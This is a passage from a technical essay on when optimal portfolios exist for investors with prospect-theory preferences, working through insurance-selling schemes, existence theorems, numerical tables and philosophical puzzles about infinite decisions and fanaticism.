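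(b/2) / (bp) = 1/(2p)

The weighted disutility of this promise is below w−(p)·u−(1/p), which is close to zero. In every other state the investor gains at least b/2. As p shrinks, b grows without limit and the probability of gaining approaches 1, so the value of the gains approaches the ceiling M. The value of the whole policy therefore approaches M too. (If the investor starts with some capital or some debt, the promise is slightly different but still below 1/p once b is large.)

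The expected loss is at most 50 cents at every stage, while the money raised is b/2 dollars. The investor therefore receives at least b dollars for each dollar of expected loss, and b has no upper limit.

No policy has a value of exactly M. *Non-Concave and Behavioural Optimal Portfolio Choice Problems* (Meireles Rodrigues, 2014), a doctoral thesis that gives fuller proofs of the joint results, proves this. Final wealth is finite in every state, so the utility of the gain is always below M. For some level below M, the chance that the utility exceeds it is therefore less than 100%. Because w+ is strictly increasing, it gives that chance a weight below 1, and the same is true at every higher level. The utility between that level and M therefore does not count in full, so the policy's value is less than M.

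The supremum is M and no policy reaches it, so there is no optimal policy. An investor who starts with nothing can get as close as they like to the value of infinite wealth. The result does not depend on the proof's assumption that utility keeps rising towards M without reaching it. If utility reached M at a gain of $100 and stayed there, only a policy that gained at least $100 in every state would be worth M, and the investor would need $100 of starting capital to afford it.

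For example, let u+(x) = 1 − e^(−x), so that M = 1, and let u−(x) = x^0.88. The investor has no capital and does not distort the probability of gains. The table shows the scheme through three crashes, first without weighting of losses and then with w−(p) = p^0.69.

| | Stock loses over 90% | Stock loses over 99% | Stock loses over 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-price density in the crash | Above 10 | Above 100 | Above 1,000 |
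| Probability of the crash | 0.0025 | 1.7 × 10^(−7) | 6.4 × 10^(−14) |
| Price of $1 of cover | 3.6 cents | 0.002 cents | 7.4 × 10^(−9) cents |
| Money raised | $5 | $50 | $500 |
| Amount owed in the crash | $140 | $2.5 million | $6.8 trillion |
| Disutility without weighting | 0.20 | 0.070 | 0.013 |
| Value without weighting | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Disutility with weighting | 1.3 | 8.8 | 154 |
| Value with weighting | −0.26 | −7.8 | −153 |

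Without weighting, the amount owed rises from $140 to $6.8 trillion, but its expected disutility falls by a factor of about sixteen because the crash becomes much less likely, and the policy's value rises towards 1. With weighting, the investor would do better not to trade, which has a value of zero.

The investor with weighting can still gain by selling a moderate amount of insurance. For this investor, the weighted disutility of raising one dollar is 0.30 when insuring against a 90% fall, 0.28 against a 99% fall and 0.65 against a 99.9% fall, with a minimum of about 0.26 at a fall of roughly 97.5%. Among policies with one fixed gain and one fixed loss, the best raises about $1.50 by insuring against a fall of that size and owes about $2,100 if it happens, which is worth about 0.40. Policies whose gains vary from state to state may do better still. For the investor without weighting, the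 disutility of raising a dollar is 0.05, 0.002 and 0.00005 for the same three falls, and it has no minimum.

### When an optimal policy does exist

The failure of this one scheme does not prove that an optimal policy exists, because some other scheme might succeed. Rásonyi and Rodrigues therefore prove a near-converse. Scale the disutility so that u−(1) = 1, and suppose that it has no ceiling. An optimal policy exists if, for some δ strictly between 0 and 1,

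w−(p) ≥ [1 / u−(1/p)]^δ for every p

Since 1/u−(1/p) is less than 1 for small p, raising it to a power below 1 makes it larger. The weights must therefore shrink markedly more slowly than 1/u−(1/p) as p approaches zero. If instead w−(p) is at most [1/u−(1/p)]^δ for some δ above 1, the near-zero condition fails and there is no optimal policy. For u−(x) = x^0.88 and w−(p) = p^0.69, w−(p) equals [1/u−(1/p)]^δ when δ = 0.69/0.88, or about 0.78. This is below 1, so the investor in the example has an optimal policy.

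The theorem as written requires the inequality at every probability, and the Tversky–Kahneman function violates it near p = 1. But the proof also works if w−(p) is at least some fixed fraction of the right-hand side, and Meireles Rodrigues notes that the Tversky–Kahneman function is never below 2^(1−1/γ) times p^γ. For the 1992 estimate of γ = 0.69, the fraction is 0.73. An investor with the 1992 functions for losses and a ceiling on the utility of gains therefore has an optimal policy in this market.

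There is also a growth assumption. For every δ between 0 and 1, there must be some ξ > 1 for which

[u−(x^ξ)]^δ / u−(x) → 0 as x → ∞

Roughly, if a large loss is raised to a power slightly above one, its disutility must grow by no more than about a power slightly above one. All power functions satisfy this condition, as do the logarithm and the logarithm of a logarithm. The exponential e^x − 1 does not, because e^(δx^ξ) eventually outgrows e^x. This is a limitation of the method, and an optimum can still exist. A more general theorem by Meireles Rodrigues also covers exponential disutility, since an investor who dislikes large losses that strongly limits them even without probability weighting.

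### Why the proof needs heavy weights on losses

The proof starts with a maximising sequence of policies and requires a limit that is itself a policy. This could fail because the gains or losses grow without bound, leaving no limit, or because the limit costs more than the investor has.

Gains contribute at most M to the value of any policy in the sequence. The values in the sequence do not fall towards minus infinity, so the weighted disutility of losses is at most some K that is the same for every policy in the sequence. In the example, not trading is worth 0 and M is 1, so any policy at least as good as not trading has a weighted disutility of at most 1.

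This bound limits the chance of a large loss. If a policy loses more than x with probability P(x), its weighted disutility is at least w−(P(x))·u−(x), because every layer of disutility up to u−(x) has at least that weight. It follows that

w−(P(x)) ≤ K / u−(x)

With the functions from the example and K = 1, this gives P(x) ≤ x^(−0.88/0.69), or about x^(−1.28). Any policy at least as good as not trading therefore has at most a 1 in 45 million chance of losing more than $1 million.

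Because the exponent 1.28 is above 1, the chance of losing more than x falls faster than 1/x, which keeps expected losses below a common bound. Without weighting, the exponent would be 0.88, and expected losses could grow without limit from one policy to the next. The growth assumption gives the same kind of bound when u− is not a power function.

The budget then limits the gains, because their price must equal the starting capital plus whatever the investor raises by promising losses. The losses are limited, so the money they raise is too. The distributions of final wealth are therefore tight, which means that for any small ε, a single finite range contains the final wealth of each policy in the sequence with probability at least 1 − ε. By Prokhorov's theorem, a tight sequence of distributions has a subsequence that converges to a probability distribution.

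The last step is to find an affordable policy with that distribution. The investor ranks the states by ρ and assigns the highest payoffs to the cheapest states, which is the least expensive way to produce a given distribution. Rásonyi and Rodrigues show that the resulting payoff is optimal because it costs no more than the starting capital and its value is at least the supremum.

Tightness alone would not be enough for this last step. Suppose an investor with no capital and no probability weighting considers a sequence of strategies, each of which raises $1 by selling insurance against a rarer crash than the last. The distributions of final wealth are tight and converge to a sure gain of $1, which costs $1 and which the investor therefore cannot afford. The debt disappears in the limit because its probability goes to zero, but the dollar it raised remains. Heavy weights on rare losses prevent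 this by bounding a slightly higher moment than the expected loss, so the part of the price that comes from very rare losses must become negligible.

This argument also assumes that ρ and 1/ρ have finite moments of every order, as a lognormal density does. Without this assumption, the near-zero condition may not guarantee an optimal policy. Suppose ρ exceeds b with probability b^(−3) for large b. A dollar of cover in those states costs 1.5·b^(−2), so to raise $1 the investor must promise b²/1.5 dollars. With the weights p^0.69 and the disutility x^0.88, the weighted disutility is about 0.7·b^(−0.31), which tends to zero. The investor can even raise ever larger sums this way while the weighted disutility still tends to zero, so it has no optimal policy despite satisfying the condition. The condition remains necessary in such a market, but crash insurance is so expensive there that the investor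 must weight rare losses even more heavily to resist selling it.

### The borderline case

Weights that only just satisfy the near-zero condition may not be enough either. If u−(x) = x^0.88 and w−(p) = p^0.88, the product is exactly 1 for every p, so the condition holds. In the lognormal example, the scheme that raises b/2 then has a weighted disutility of 0.40, 0.46 and 0.48 for the three crashes, rising towards 0.54, so the scheme doesn't approach the ceiling.

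Rásonyi and Rodrigues state that small changes to the proof show that there is still no optimal policy when the two exponents are equal. One change that works is to raise √b dollars instead of b/2. The promise is then at most 1/(p√b), and its weighted disutility is at most b^(−0.44). In the example, this disutility falls from 0.27 to 0.11 and then 0.04, while the gain still grows without limit. The values of the policies are 0.69, 0.89 and 0.96, again approaching 1.

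The same argument applies to slightly heavier weights. If w−(p) behaves like p^0.88·ln(1/p) near zero, the product grows without limit, but only as fast as ln(1/p). In the lognormal market, ln(1/p) grows roughly like the square of ln b, which is too slow to offset b^(−0.44). The near-zero condition is therefore not sufficient even when the product goes to infinity, which is why the converse includes the margin that δ provides.

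With logarithmic disutility the trick gains almost nothing, because dividing an enormous loss by √b barely changes its logarithm. Suppose u−(x) = ln(1 + x) and w−(p) = ln 2 / ln(1 + 1/p), so that the product w−(p)u−(1/p) is always ln 2, or about 0.69. Neither theorem settles whether an optimal policy exists in this case. Meireles Rodrigues proves that if the lower limit of the product is a finite number l, the supremum is at least M − l. With M = 1, the supremum for this investor is therefore at least about 0.31.

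### Why the weights on gains play no part

Neither theorem puts any condition on w+ beyond being continuous and increasing from 0 to 1, because the insurance scheme produces gains that are almost certain. As their probability approaches 1, so does their weight. If the investor in the example used the 1992 weights for gains, the 99.75% chance of avoiding a 90% crash would have a weight of 0.96, and the chance of avoiding a 99% crash would have a weight of 0.9999.

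When gains are bounded, rare gains alone cannot prevent an optimal policy from existing. A gain with probability p adds at most M·w+(p) to the value of a policy, and this goes to zero with p however large the prize is. The limit on overweighting rare gains therefore applies only when gains are unbounded.

The size of the upper bound M does not affect whether an optimal policy exists either. When the near-zero condition fails, doubling M doubles the supremum, but the investor still cannot attain it. When an optimal policy exists, both M and w+ affect which policy is optimal and how much it is worth.

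### Which combinations pass

The table applies the results to common functions in a market with a lognormal density. The exponents a and c are positive, and the Prelec parameter α is below 1.

| Disutility of losses | Weighting of losses | Product as p falls to zero | Optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x^a | p^c | p^(c − a) | Yes if c < a, no if c ≥ a |
| x^a | Tversky–Kahneman | Close to p^(γ − a) | Yes if γ < a, no if γ ≥ a |
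| x^a | Prelec | Grows without limit | Yes |
| x^a with a > 1 | None | Grows without limit | Yes |
| x^a with a ≤ 1 | None | Falls to zero, or equals 1 if a = 1 | No |
| ln(1 + x) | Power or Prelec | Falls to zero | No |
| Bounded | Any continuous function | Falls to zero | No |

If disutility grows faster than the size of the loss, the investor does not need to distort probabilities to have an optimal policy. With u−(x) = x², for example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million has an expected disutility of a million. If disutility grows more slowly than the loss, as in the 1992 estimates, the investor must overweight rare losses. Such an investor would be drawn into ever larger promises if it judged the probabilities correctly, even though overweighting is usually considered an error of judgement.

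The faster the investor's disutility flattens out, the more the investor must overweight rare losses. At a probability p of one in a million, the borderline weight u−(1)/u−(1/p) is about 5 times p when the disutility is x^0.88, 1,000 times p when it is √x, and about 50,000 times p, or 0.05, when it is ln(1 + x).

Even the Prelec function does not overweight rare losses this strongly. With the parameters α = 0.65 and β = 1, its product with logarithmic disutility falls from 0.31 at a probability of 1% to 0.056 at one in a million and 0.005 at one in a trillion. The investor therefore has no optimal policy, although the same weights would be more than enough for any power function. Rásonyi and Rodrigues also construct a disutility that matches Prelec's weights, u−(x) = exp(a·(ln x)^α) for x above 1, which grows more slowly than any power of x but faster than any power of ln x. An investor with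 this disutility and a Prelec function with the same α has an optimal policy if β < a and none if β > a.

All these conclusions depend on the limit as the probability approaches zero, far below the probabilities in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. Two weighting functions can fit their data equally well even though only one satisfies the condition. The estimates therefore show that a plausible formula satisfies the condition, but not that people's actual probability weighting does.

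### When losses are bounded too

Several economists have argued that disutility should have a ceiling as well. The near-zero condition shows why an investor with such a ceiling never has an optimal policy in this market. If u−(x) never exceeds K, the product is at most K·w−(p), and w−(p) falls to zero with p because w− is continuous and w−(0) = 0. With K = 1 and the same Prelec weights, the weighted disutility is at most 0.041 for the 90% crash, 0.0026 for the 99% crash and 0.0001 for the 99.9% crash, whatever the investor promises to pay. Once the disutility of a loss is near the ceiling, owing a thousand times more adds almost nothing to it.

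Bounded losses can rule out an optimum even when no event is rare. Meireles Rodrigues gives an example with one stock, one trading date and only two outcomes. The stock costs $1 and doubles with probability 1/3 or falls to 25 cents with probability 2/3. The investor has no capital, utility functions u+(x) = 1 − e^(−x/2) and u−(x) = 1 − e^(−x), and weighting functions w+(p) = p^(1/2) and w−(p) = p^(1/4).

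If the investor sells n borrowed shares, it gains 0.75n when the stock falls and loses n when it doubles. The value of this position is

0.816·(1 − e^(−0.375n)) − 0.760·(1 − e^(−n))

For small n the value is negative, because the investor feels the loss more than the gain. As n grows, both exponentials vanish and the value approaches 0.057. It is about 0.037 at n = 10 and about 0.056 at n = 20. Buying shares instead always gives a negative value. The investor therefore wants to sell as many shares as possible, so no number is best.

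An unbounded disutility would stop this investor, because the loss of n dollars would outweigh any bounded gain as n grows. Rásonyi (2014), in *Optimal investment with bounded above utilities in discrete time markets*, proved that an optimal policy then exists in every arbitrage-free market with finitely many trading dates, provided that the investor does not distort probabilities.

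## Where an optimum exists anyway, and what follows where none does

The insurance scheme works only if the investor can trade claims on ever rarer events and owe ever larger sums. If either is impossible and gains are bounded, an optimal policy usually exists, even when rare losses carry almost no weight.

### A recipe for existence

Mathematicians usually prove that an optimum exists in three steps. They take a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum and show that the outcome distributions of some subsequence converge. They then show that an available policy produces the limiting distribution. Finally, they show that this policy is worth at least as much as the limit of the values in the sequence, which makes it optimal. The first two steps work if the set of available distributions is compact, meaning that every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member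 of the set. The third works if the value function never drops in the limit, so a value function with this property has a maximum on any compact set.

Any of these steps can fail. If an agent may ask for any number of dollars, its maximising sequence grows without bound and has no limit. The investor who raises $1 by selling insurance against ever rarer crashes approaches a sure gain of $1 but cannot afford it. The value can also drop at the limit. For example, suppose an agent values each gain at its size in dollars and does not distort probabilities, and policy n pays $n with probability 1/n and nothing otherwise. Every policy is worth 1, but the distributions converge to a sure payment of nothing, which is worth 0.

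If gains are bounded, such a drop cannot happen, because very rare gains add almost nothing to the value of a policy. A rare loss may disappear in the limit, but this only raises the value. The argument requires w+ to be continuous. Under the discontinuous function that Dierkes and Sejdiu recommend, a $100 prize adds at least a tenth of its utility to the value of a policy however small its probability becomes, but adds nothing when the probability is zero.

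With bounded gains and continuous weights, the question is therefore whether the set of available distributions is compact.

### Finitely many options, capped positions and a floor on wealth

An agent with finitely many options can compare them one by one, so one of them is best whatever its utility and weighting functions. A limit on stakes can also ensure that an optimum exists. If an investor trades once, in finitely many assets, and may hold or sell at most 1,000 shares of each, the permitted positions form a closed and bounded set, and one of them is optimal. Baggiani, Herdegen and Khan (2025), in *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection*, point out that limits on borrowing and short selling often restore an optimum. They add that this changes the problem, because an outside rule, rather than the investor's own preferences, then ensures that an optimum exists.

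If the utility of gains is bounded, a floor on wealth guarantees an optimal policy for every continuous w−, even with continuous trading and bounded disutility of losses. Suppose that no policy may lose more than L dollars in any state. At zero interest, a dollar in every state costs $1, so the investor can raise at most L dollars by promising losses. The gains then cost at most L plus the starting capital, which limits the chance of very large gains and makes the distributions tight. Because no loss exceeds L, losses that become ever rarer along a sequence of policies also contribute ever less to the price, so the limit of the sequence is still affordable.

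The same floor must apply to every policy, because the worst loss in the insurance scheme is finite at each stage but grows without limit. In their paper on power functions, Rásonyi and Rodrigues note that an earlier model by Berkelaar, Kouwenberg and Post has a finite supremum without any probability weighting, because it requires wealth to stay nonnegative. They suspect that the problem in their own market arises because the available payoffs are so rich and wealth is unconstrained.

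Some common risk limits do not impose a floor. Value at risk at the 99% level restricts the loss that an investor exceeds with a probability of at most 1%, but not the size of rarer losses. Suppose a bond costs $1 and pays $1.02 with probability 99.5% and nothing otherwise. An investor who maximises expected wealth and borrows at zero interest expects to earn about 1.5 cents on each bond and wants to buy as many as possible. The limit never restricts these purchases, because the probability of default is only 0.5%. Baggiani and colleagues use a leveraged bond of this kind to show that a value-at-risk limit may not ensure that an optimum exists. A limit on expected shortfall, which averages over the worst outcomes, can also fail if the profit is large enough relative to the loss from default.

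### Finitely many trading dates

With finitely many trading dates and assets, an optimum can exist without a floor on utility. For investors who do not distort probabilities, Rásonyi's existence theorem requires only that utility be continuous, bounded above for gains and unbounded below for losses, and that no fixed sum of money, measured against the reference point, have an expected utility of minus infinity. Earlier results required disutility to grow at least as fast as some power of the loss. Rásonyi's theorem also covers logarithmic disutility, for which no optimum exists in the continuous-time market without probability weighting.

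A second theorem extends this result to cumulative prospect theory. It again requires bounded gains and unbounded disutility of losses, and the investor must have access to some independent randomness. It places no condition on w− near zero, so w− may vanish there arbitrarily fast.

The reason is that a market without arbitrage keeps losses from becoming too rare. Arbitrage is a trade that cannot lose money and may make some. Buying a stock that could rise but never fall would be arbitrage, so without arbitrage every stock whose price can change must have at least some probability κ of falling by at least some amount β. Doubling the number of shares doubles the loss but leaves its probability unchanged. The same holds for any combination of assets, apart from positions that cannot affect wealth. *On Optimal Investment for a Behavioural Investor in Multiperiod Incomplete Market Models* (Carassus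 and Rásonyi, 2018) gives the example of a price change spread evenly between −$1 and $1. An investor who holds n shares, or sells n borrowed ones, then has a one-in-four chance of losing at least n/2 dollars.

Holding n shares therefore has a weighted disutility of at least w−(κ)·u−(βn). Since κ is fixed and u− is unbounded, this lower bound exceeds M once n is large enough, and every larger position is worse than not trading. The argument uses only the value of w− at κ, so it does not depend on how w− behaves near zero.

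For example, suppose a stock rises or falls by $1 with equal probability. The investor has no capital, u+(x) = 1 − e^(−x), u−(x) = x^0.88 and undistorted probabilities for gains. Let w−(p) = p^10, which fails the near-zero condition badly and gives the 50% chance of a loss a weight of only 1/1,024. The value of n shares is

0.5·(1 − e^(−n)) − n^0.88/1024

This is negative for every n above about 1,200, so the investor can ignore all larger positions. The best choice is about 6.6 shares, with a value of 0.494. In the continuous-time market, an investor with the same preferences would make ever larger promises.

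With several dates, the investor cannot be sure of recovering an early loss later. Rásonyi shows that, whatever has happened so far, a position has a positive probability of a loss proportional to its size, after which every later trade also loses or breaks even. So if the investor took ever larger positions at some date, the final losses would also grow, with a probability that does not shrink to zero. The values of a maximising sequence rule this out, and applying this argument to each date in turn shows that the positions are tight.

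The proof requires w−(p) to be positive for every p above zero. The theorem as stated assumes only that w− is continuous and never decreases, which is not enough. Suppose the stock rises by $1 with probability 95% and falls by $1 with probability 5%, and w− is zero up to 5% and increases after that. The investor then gives the possible loss no weight, so each additional share raises the value of the position and no number of shares is best.

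Restricting trading to finitely many dates is also less of a safeguard when there are many dates. Suppose the price of the stock in the lognormal example moves up or down by a fixed factor on each of N evenly spaced dates. The rarest event is N falls in a row, and a dollar of cover against it costs 2^(−N) dollars. With ten dates, an investor who raises $5 by selling this cover owes $5,120 with a probability of about 1 in 46,000, and the disutility without weighting is 0.04. With fifty dates, the investor owes $5.6 quadrillion, but the disutility is only about 0.00003. An optimal policy exists for every N, and its value approaches the ceiling as trading becomes more frequent. No policy with a fixed worst loss can approach the ceiling, so the largest loss that the optimal policy accepts must grow without limit.

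The number of assets has to be finite for the same reason. The continuous-time investor in effect chooses once among all payoffs that depend on the state-price density, so an investor who could trade all of those payoffs on a single date would face the same problem.

### A coin flip with bounded losses

If the disutility of losses has a ceiling, even a fair coin can leave an investor who does not distort probabilities without an optimum. Rásonyi considers a stock that rises or falls by $1 with equal probability and an investor for whom the utility function is always steeper at a gain of x than at a loss of x. One such investor has u+(x) = 1 − e^(−x) and u−(x) = (1 − e^(−2x))/2. If this investor buys or sells n shares, the value of the position is

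0.5·(1 − e^(−n)) − 0.25·(1 − e^(−2n)) = 0.25·(1 − e^(−n))²

The value is 0.10 for one share and 0.247 for five. Every additional share increases it, and it approaches 0.25 without reaching it.

This investor is the opposite of loss averse, but loss aversion only changes the odds at which the problem appears. Let the disutility be 2.25·(1 − e^(−x)), so that every loss hurts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases. The investor now refuses a fair coin, and not trading is optimal. If the stock rises with probability 80%, however, n shares are worth 0.35·(1 − e^(−n)), and again no number of shares is best. The same is true whenever the probability of a rise is above 69%.

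### Large losses against large gains

For an investor who trades only once, the large-loss aversion degree settles many of these cases. He and Zhou (2011), in *Portfolio Choice Under Cumulative Prospect Theory*, define it as the limit of u−(x)/u+(x) as x grows, which compares the pain of a very large loss with the pleasure of an equal gain. In their model with one stock and one riskless asset, it is critical to whether the supremum is finite. With power functions x^α for gains and x^β for losses, the degree is infinite if α < β, 1 if α = β and zero if α > β.

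With bounded gains and unbounded disutility, the degree is always infinite, because the numerator grows without limit and the denominator does not. Rásonyi proved that an optimum exists in this case. If both functions are bounded, the degree is finite and the result depends on the odds, as in the coin example.

Baggiani and colleagues use nearly the same ratio for investors who do not distort probabilities and who trade once in several assets. For a broad class of utility functions, they show that an optimum exists in every arbitrage-free market if and only if the ratio is infinite or the investor's risk limit rejects any payoff that can lose money once that payoff is scaled up enough. The entropic risk measure, which penalises losses exponentially, meets the second condition. Value at risk and expected shortfall do not, although an investor bound by either may still have an optimum in a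 particular market.

The degree is no longer sufficient once the investor can trade repeatedly. Rásonyi and Rodrigues show that in the continuous-time market, α < β does not even guarantee a finite supremum. Carassus and Rásonyi find a similar failure with two dates and unbounded gains. On the first date, the price moves by an amount uniformly distributed between −$1 and $1, and the investor does not trade. On the second date, the investor bets on a fair coin and chooses the size of the bet based on the earlier move, so that the bet exceeds y dollars with probability y^(−ℓ). Suppose the investor's utility is a power function and the probability weights are p^γ for gains and p^δ for losses. If α/γ is greater than β/δ, some ℓ makes the value of the gains infinite and that of the losses finite.

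The 1992 estimates give 1.44 and 1.28 for these two ratios, so ℓ = 1.35 works. An investor with those estimates would turn down a bet of any fixed size on the coin, because the loss would outweigh the gain, but would give infinite value to a bet whose size is random in this way. This construction fails if gains are bounded.

### Why the investor may need a random device

An agent that maximises expected utility never needs to randomise, since a lottery between two policies is worth no more than the better of the two. An agent that distorts probabilities can value the lottery more than either policy. Under the 1992 functions, a fair coin that wins $220 or loses $100 has a value of −10.3, so the agent refuses the bet. If a random device instead gives the agent a 2% chance of taking the bet, the chances of winning and losing are 1% each, with weights of 0.055 and 0.040, and the value is about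 1.2. The agent therefore prefers this lottery both to taking the bet and to refusing it.

Without randomisation, an optimal policy may also fail to exist, because the limit of a maximising sequence may be a policy that only a random device can carry out. Rásonyi constructs a market in which the investor learns a number U between 0 and 1 before trading. The stock then falls by $1 or rises by an amount that depends slightly on U. In the nth policy, the number of shares climbs from 1 to 2 and drops back n times as U goes from 0 to 1. As n grows, the number of shares changes so quickly with U that the two become practically independent, and in the limit the investor holds a random number of shares independent of U. No rule based on U alone gives the same distribution of outcomes, so the set of available distributions is not compact, even though the investor never holds more than two shares.

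An investor who can draw an independent random number can carry out the limiting policy directly. Rásonyi assumes that such randomness is available at every date and considers this a mild requirement, since real markets are noisy. *Optimal investment under behavioural criteria* (Rásonyi and Rodríguez-Villarreal, 2014) assumes only one random number, drawn before trading begins, in its existence results for power-like functions with unbounded gains. One of those results holds if α < β, α/γ < β and δ ≤ 1, so the investor need not overweight rare losses. In the continuous-time market, however, the supremum is infinite for an investor with δ = 1 and β < 1.

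The table lists the cases for an investor with bounded gains and continuous weighting functions. The rows on continuous trading are for a market with a lognormal state-price density.

| What the investor may do | Optimum if disutility of losses is unbounded? | Optimum if it is bounded? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among finitely many options | Yes | Yes |
| Trade once, with a limit on positions | Yes | Yes |
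| Trade continuously, with one floor on wealth for all policies | Yes | Yes |
| Trade on finitely many dates, without limits | Yes, if w−(p) > 0 for every p > 0 and independent randomness is available | Depends on the market |
| Trade continuously, without a common floor | Only if rare losses have enough weight | Never |

### Does it matter that no policy is best?

An investor without an optimum can still come within any distance ε of the supremum. Rásonyi and Rodrigues object that such policies tend to be extreme and that numerical methods may fail to converge. The objection about convergence is weak for their own theorem, because when the near-zero condition fails, the supremum is known to be M and the insurance scheme gives an explicit way to approach it. A computer could follow the scheme until the value reached 0.99·M and then stop. The objection about extreme positions is more serious,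 because the resulting policy might involve owing millions or trillions of dollars.

Philosophers have studied simpler choices with no best option. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes one that John Pollock posed in 1983, about a bottle of EverBetter Wine that improves forever. Whatever day the owner picks to drink it, the next day would be better, but an owner who always waits never drinks it. Cliff Landesman described a charitable trust with the same structure, which does more good the longer the trustees let the fund grow but none if they never spend it. Adding "never" to the possible dates makes the set of options compact, but the value drops at the new option.

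*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) discusses several puzzles of this type. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve. She enjoys every slice, but she will be expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does with the other slices, taking one more makes her better off, but if she follows this reasoning for every slice, she will be expelled. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (Bartha, Barker and Hájek, 2014) compares her position to having intransitive preferences, since a series of apparent improvements leads to a much worse outcome. Her preferences, however, show no obvious defect.

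Eve could avoid the disaster if she could bind herself in advance to taking, say, a thousand slices. Arntzenius and colleagues defend standard decision theory by arguing that a rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only when agents cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010) replies in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and should be rejected. The investor who accepts every improvement to its plan resembles the owner of the wine, because it keeps revising the plan and never trades. An investor who can commit to a plan avoids this problem but still has to choose which one.

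The usual answer is to satisfice, which means choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. This seems right for the wine. An owner who waits fifty years has an excellent bottle, and waiting ten more years would have done no harm. Satisficing is less helpful to the investor, because each improvement in value comes with a larger possible catastrophe, and the size of the catastrophe is barely reflected in the value.

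### Nearly equal values, very different catastrophes

In the lognormal example, the investor without probability weighting can approach a value of 1 but never reach it. With a cap on losses, the same investor has an optimal policy, which the table shows for three caps.

| Largest permitted loss | Value of the optimal policy | Probability of the largest loss | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.934 | 1 in 9,100 | $4.50 |
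| $1 million | 0.991 | 1 in 26 million | $7.00 |
| $1 billion | 0.9986 | 1 in 67 billion | $9.10 |

Raising the cap from $1 million to $1 billion adds less than 0.01 to the value and about $2 to the median gain, but it also makes the largest loss a thousand times greater. An investor who is satisfied with any value above 0.99 could choose either policy.

The possible loss also depends heavily on the level of value that satisfies the investor. To reach a value of 0.9, the investor must accept a possible loss of a little under $300. A value of 0.99 requires about $600,000, and a value of 0.999 requires about $4 billion. Choosing between 0.99 and 0.999 as a tolerance for a computer program therefore determines how large a debt the program will take on, though it may look like a matter of numerical precision. A more careful satisficer would set a level of value and then, among the policies that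 reach it, choose the one with the smallest worst loss.

Even when an optimal policy exists, a policy with nearly the same value may still risk catastrophe. Suppose the investor weights a loss of probability p by p^0.69 and so has an optimal policy. Adding a separate 10^(−20) chance of losing $1 trillion would add only about 0.0006 in weighted disutility. But this investor, unlike the one without weighting, has no reason to look for such risks.

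In all three rows of the table, the investor's losses are always as large as the cap permits. Suppose the investor owes $500,000 in a crash and the cap is $1 million. It could instead owe $1 million in the worse half of the crash states and nothing in the other half. This raises at least as much money, because dollars are worth more in the worse half. It also causes less disutility, because a loss of $1 million hurts less than twice as much as a loss of $500,000. The investor therefore moves every loss up to the cap. An optimum exists, but the size of the investor's losses in a crash is determined by where the cap is set.

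Heavy weights on rare losses can change this. Zhang, Jin and Zhou (2011) solved the continuous-time problem with an upper limit on losses, because their earlier, unconstrained model allowed catastrophic losses in bad states. The optimal policy generally has three parts: gains in good states, a moderate fixed loss in intermediate states and the largest permitted loss in bad states. In a talk on this work, *Behavioural Portfolio Selection with Loss Control*, Jin, Zhou and Zhang (2010) show when only one of the two losses occurs. They assume that the disutility of a loss x is proportional to x^α and that the investor gives the worst states a weight of q^β, where q is the market price of a dollar paid in those states. If β is at least α, the investor loses the maximum in every losing state. If β is below α, the weight falls more slowly as the states become rarer, and the investor takes the same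 moderate loss in all losing states.

The investor with the weights p^0.69 belongs to the second group in practice. Under its best policy in the lognormal market, the investor owes a few thousand dollars in a crash, so a cap of $1 million would not change that policy.

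## Ignoring, capping or overweighting tiny probabilities

An investor who gives rare losses too little weight will accept a small risk of a catastrophe of any size. Philosophers have worried more about rare gains. They call an agent fanatical if it would give up any sure good for any chance, however small, of a large enough payoff.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor choosing which of two charities to give $2,000. One would certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to run minds on positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future. The donation might have only one chance in 10^100 of making the research succeed, but success would create infinitely many happy lives. A donor who maximises expected value funds the research, and would do so even if the malaria charity could save a billion people. Wilkinson shares the intuition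 that this is wrong but argues that every way of avoiding it is worse.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

The best-known argument for fanaticism uses a series of small steps. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9%, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 99.8%, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 trades, the ticket would give 10^50,000 years, but with a probability below 1 in 10^21, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

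The general argument has four steps:

1. Start with any sure payoff.
2. Assume that a large enough increase in a payoff always makes up for a slight decrease in its probability.
3. There is then a series of tickets, each better than the one before, along which the probability falls to any positive level we like.
4. If A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, the last ticket is better than the sure payoff.

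Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore deny either the assumption in step 2 or the transitivity in step 4. Beckstead and Thomas call denying the assumption "timidity". They find both timidity and fanaticism, which they call "recklessness", hard to believe, and do not choose between them.

An agent whose utility is bounded above is timid. If its utility for x years is 1 − 1/(1 + x), it accepts three trades and holds a ticket for 1,000 years, with an expected utility of 0.9960. It refuses the fourth trade, which offers 10,000 years for another 0.1% of risk, because that ticket has an expected utility of only 0.9959.

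Wilkinson concedes that some people will reject step 2, and adds a dilemma. Suppose an agent would never give up a sure benefit of 100 units for a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize. If it would give up a sure benefit of 1 unit for such a chance, then multiplying every payoff by 100 reverses its preference, although the choice has the same structure. A ceiling on utility leads to this reversal. The agent may instead refuse to give up any sure benefit. Then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one, however large, is better than any prize at the higher one, however small. A cut-off for small probabilities leads to this sudden break. Wilkinson grants that the reversal is reasonable for dollars, because they matter less to people who already have many, and objects to it only for moral value.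 The dilemma is therefore a weak objection to an investor with bounded utility for money.

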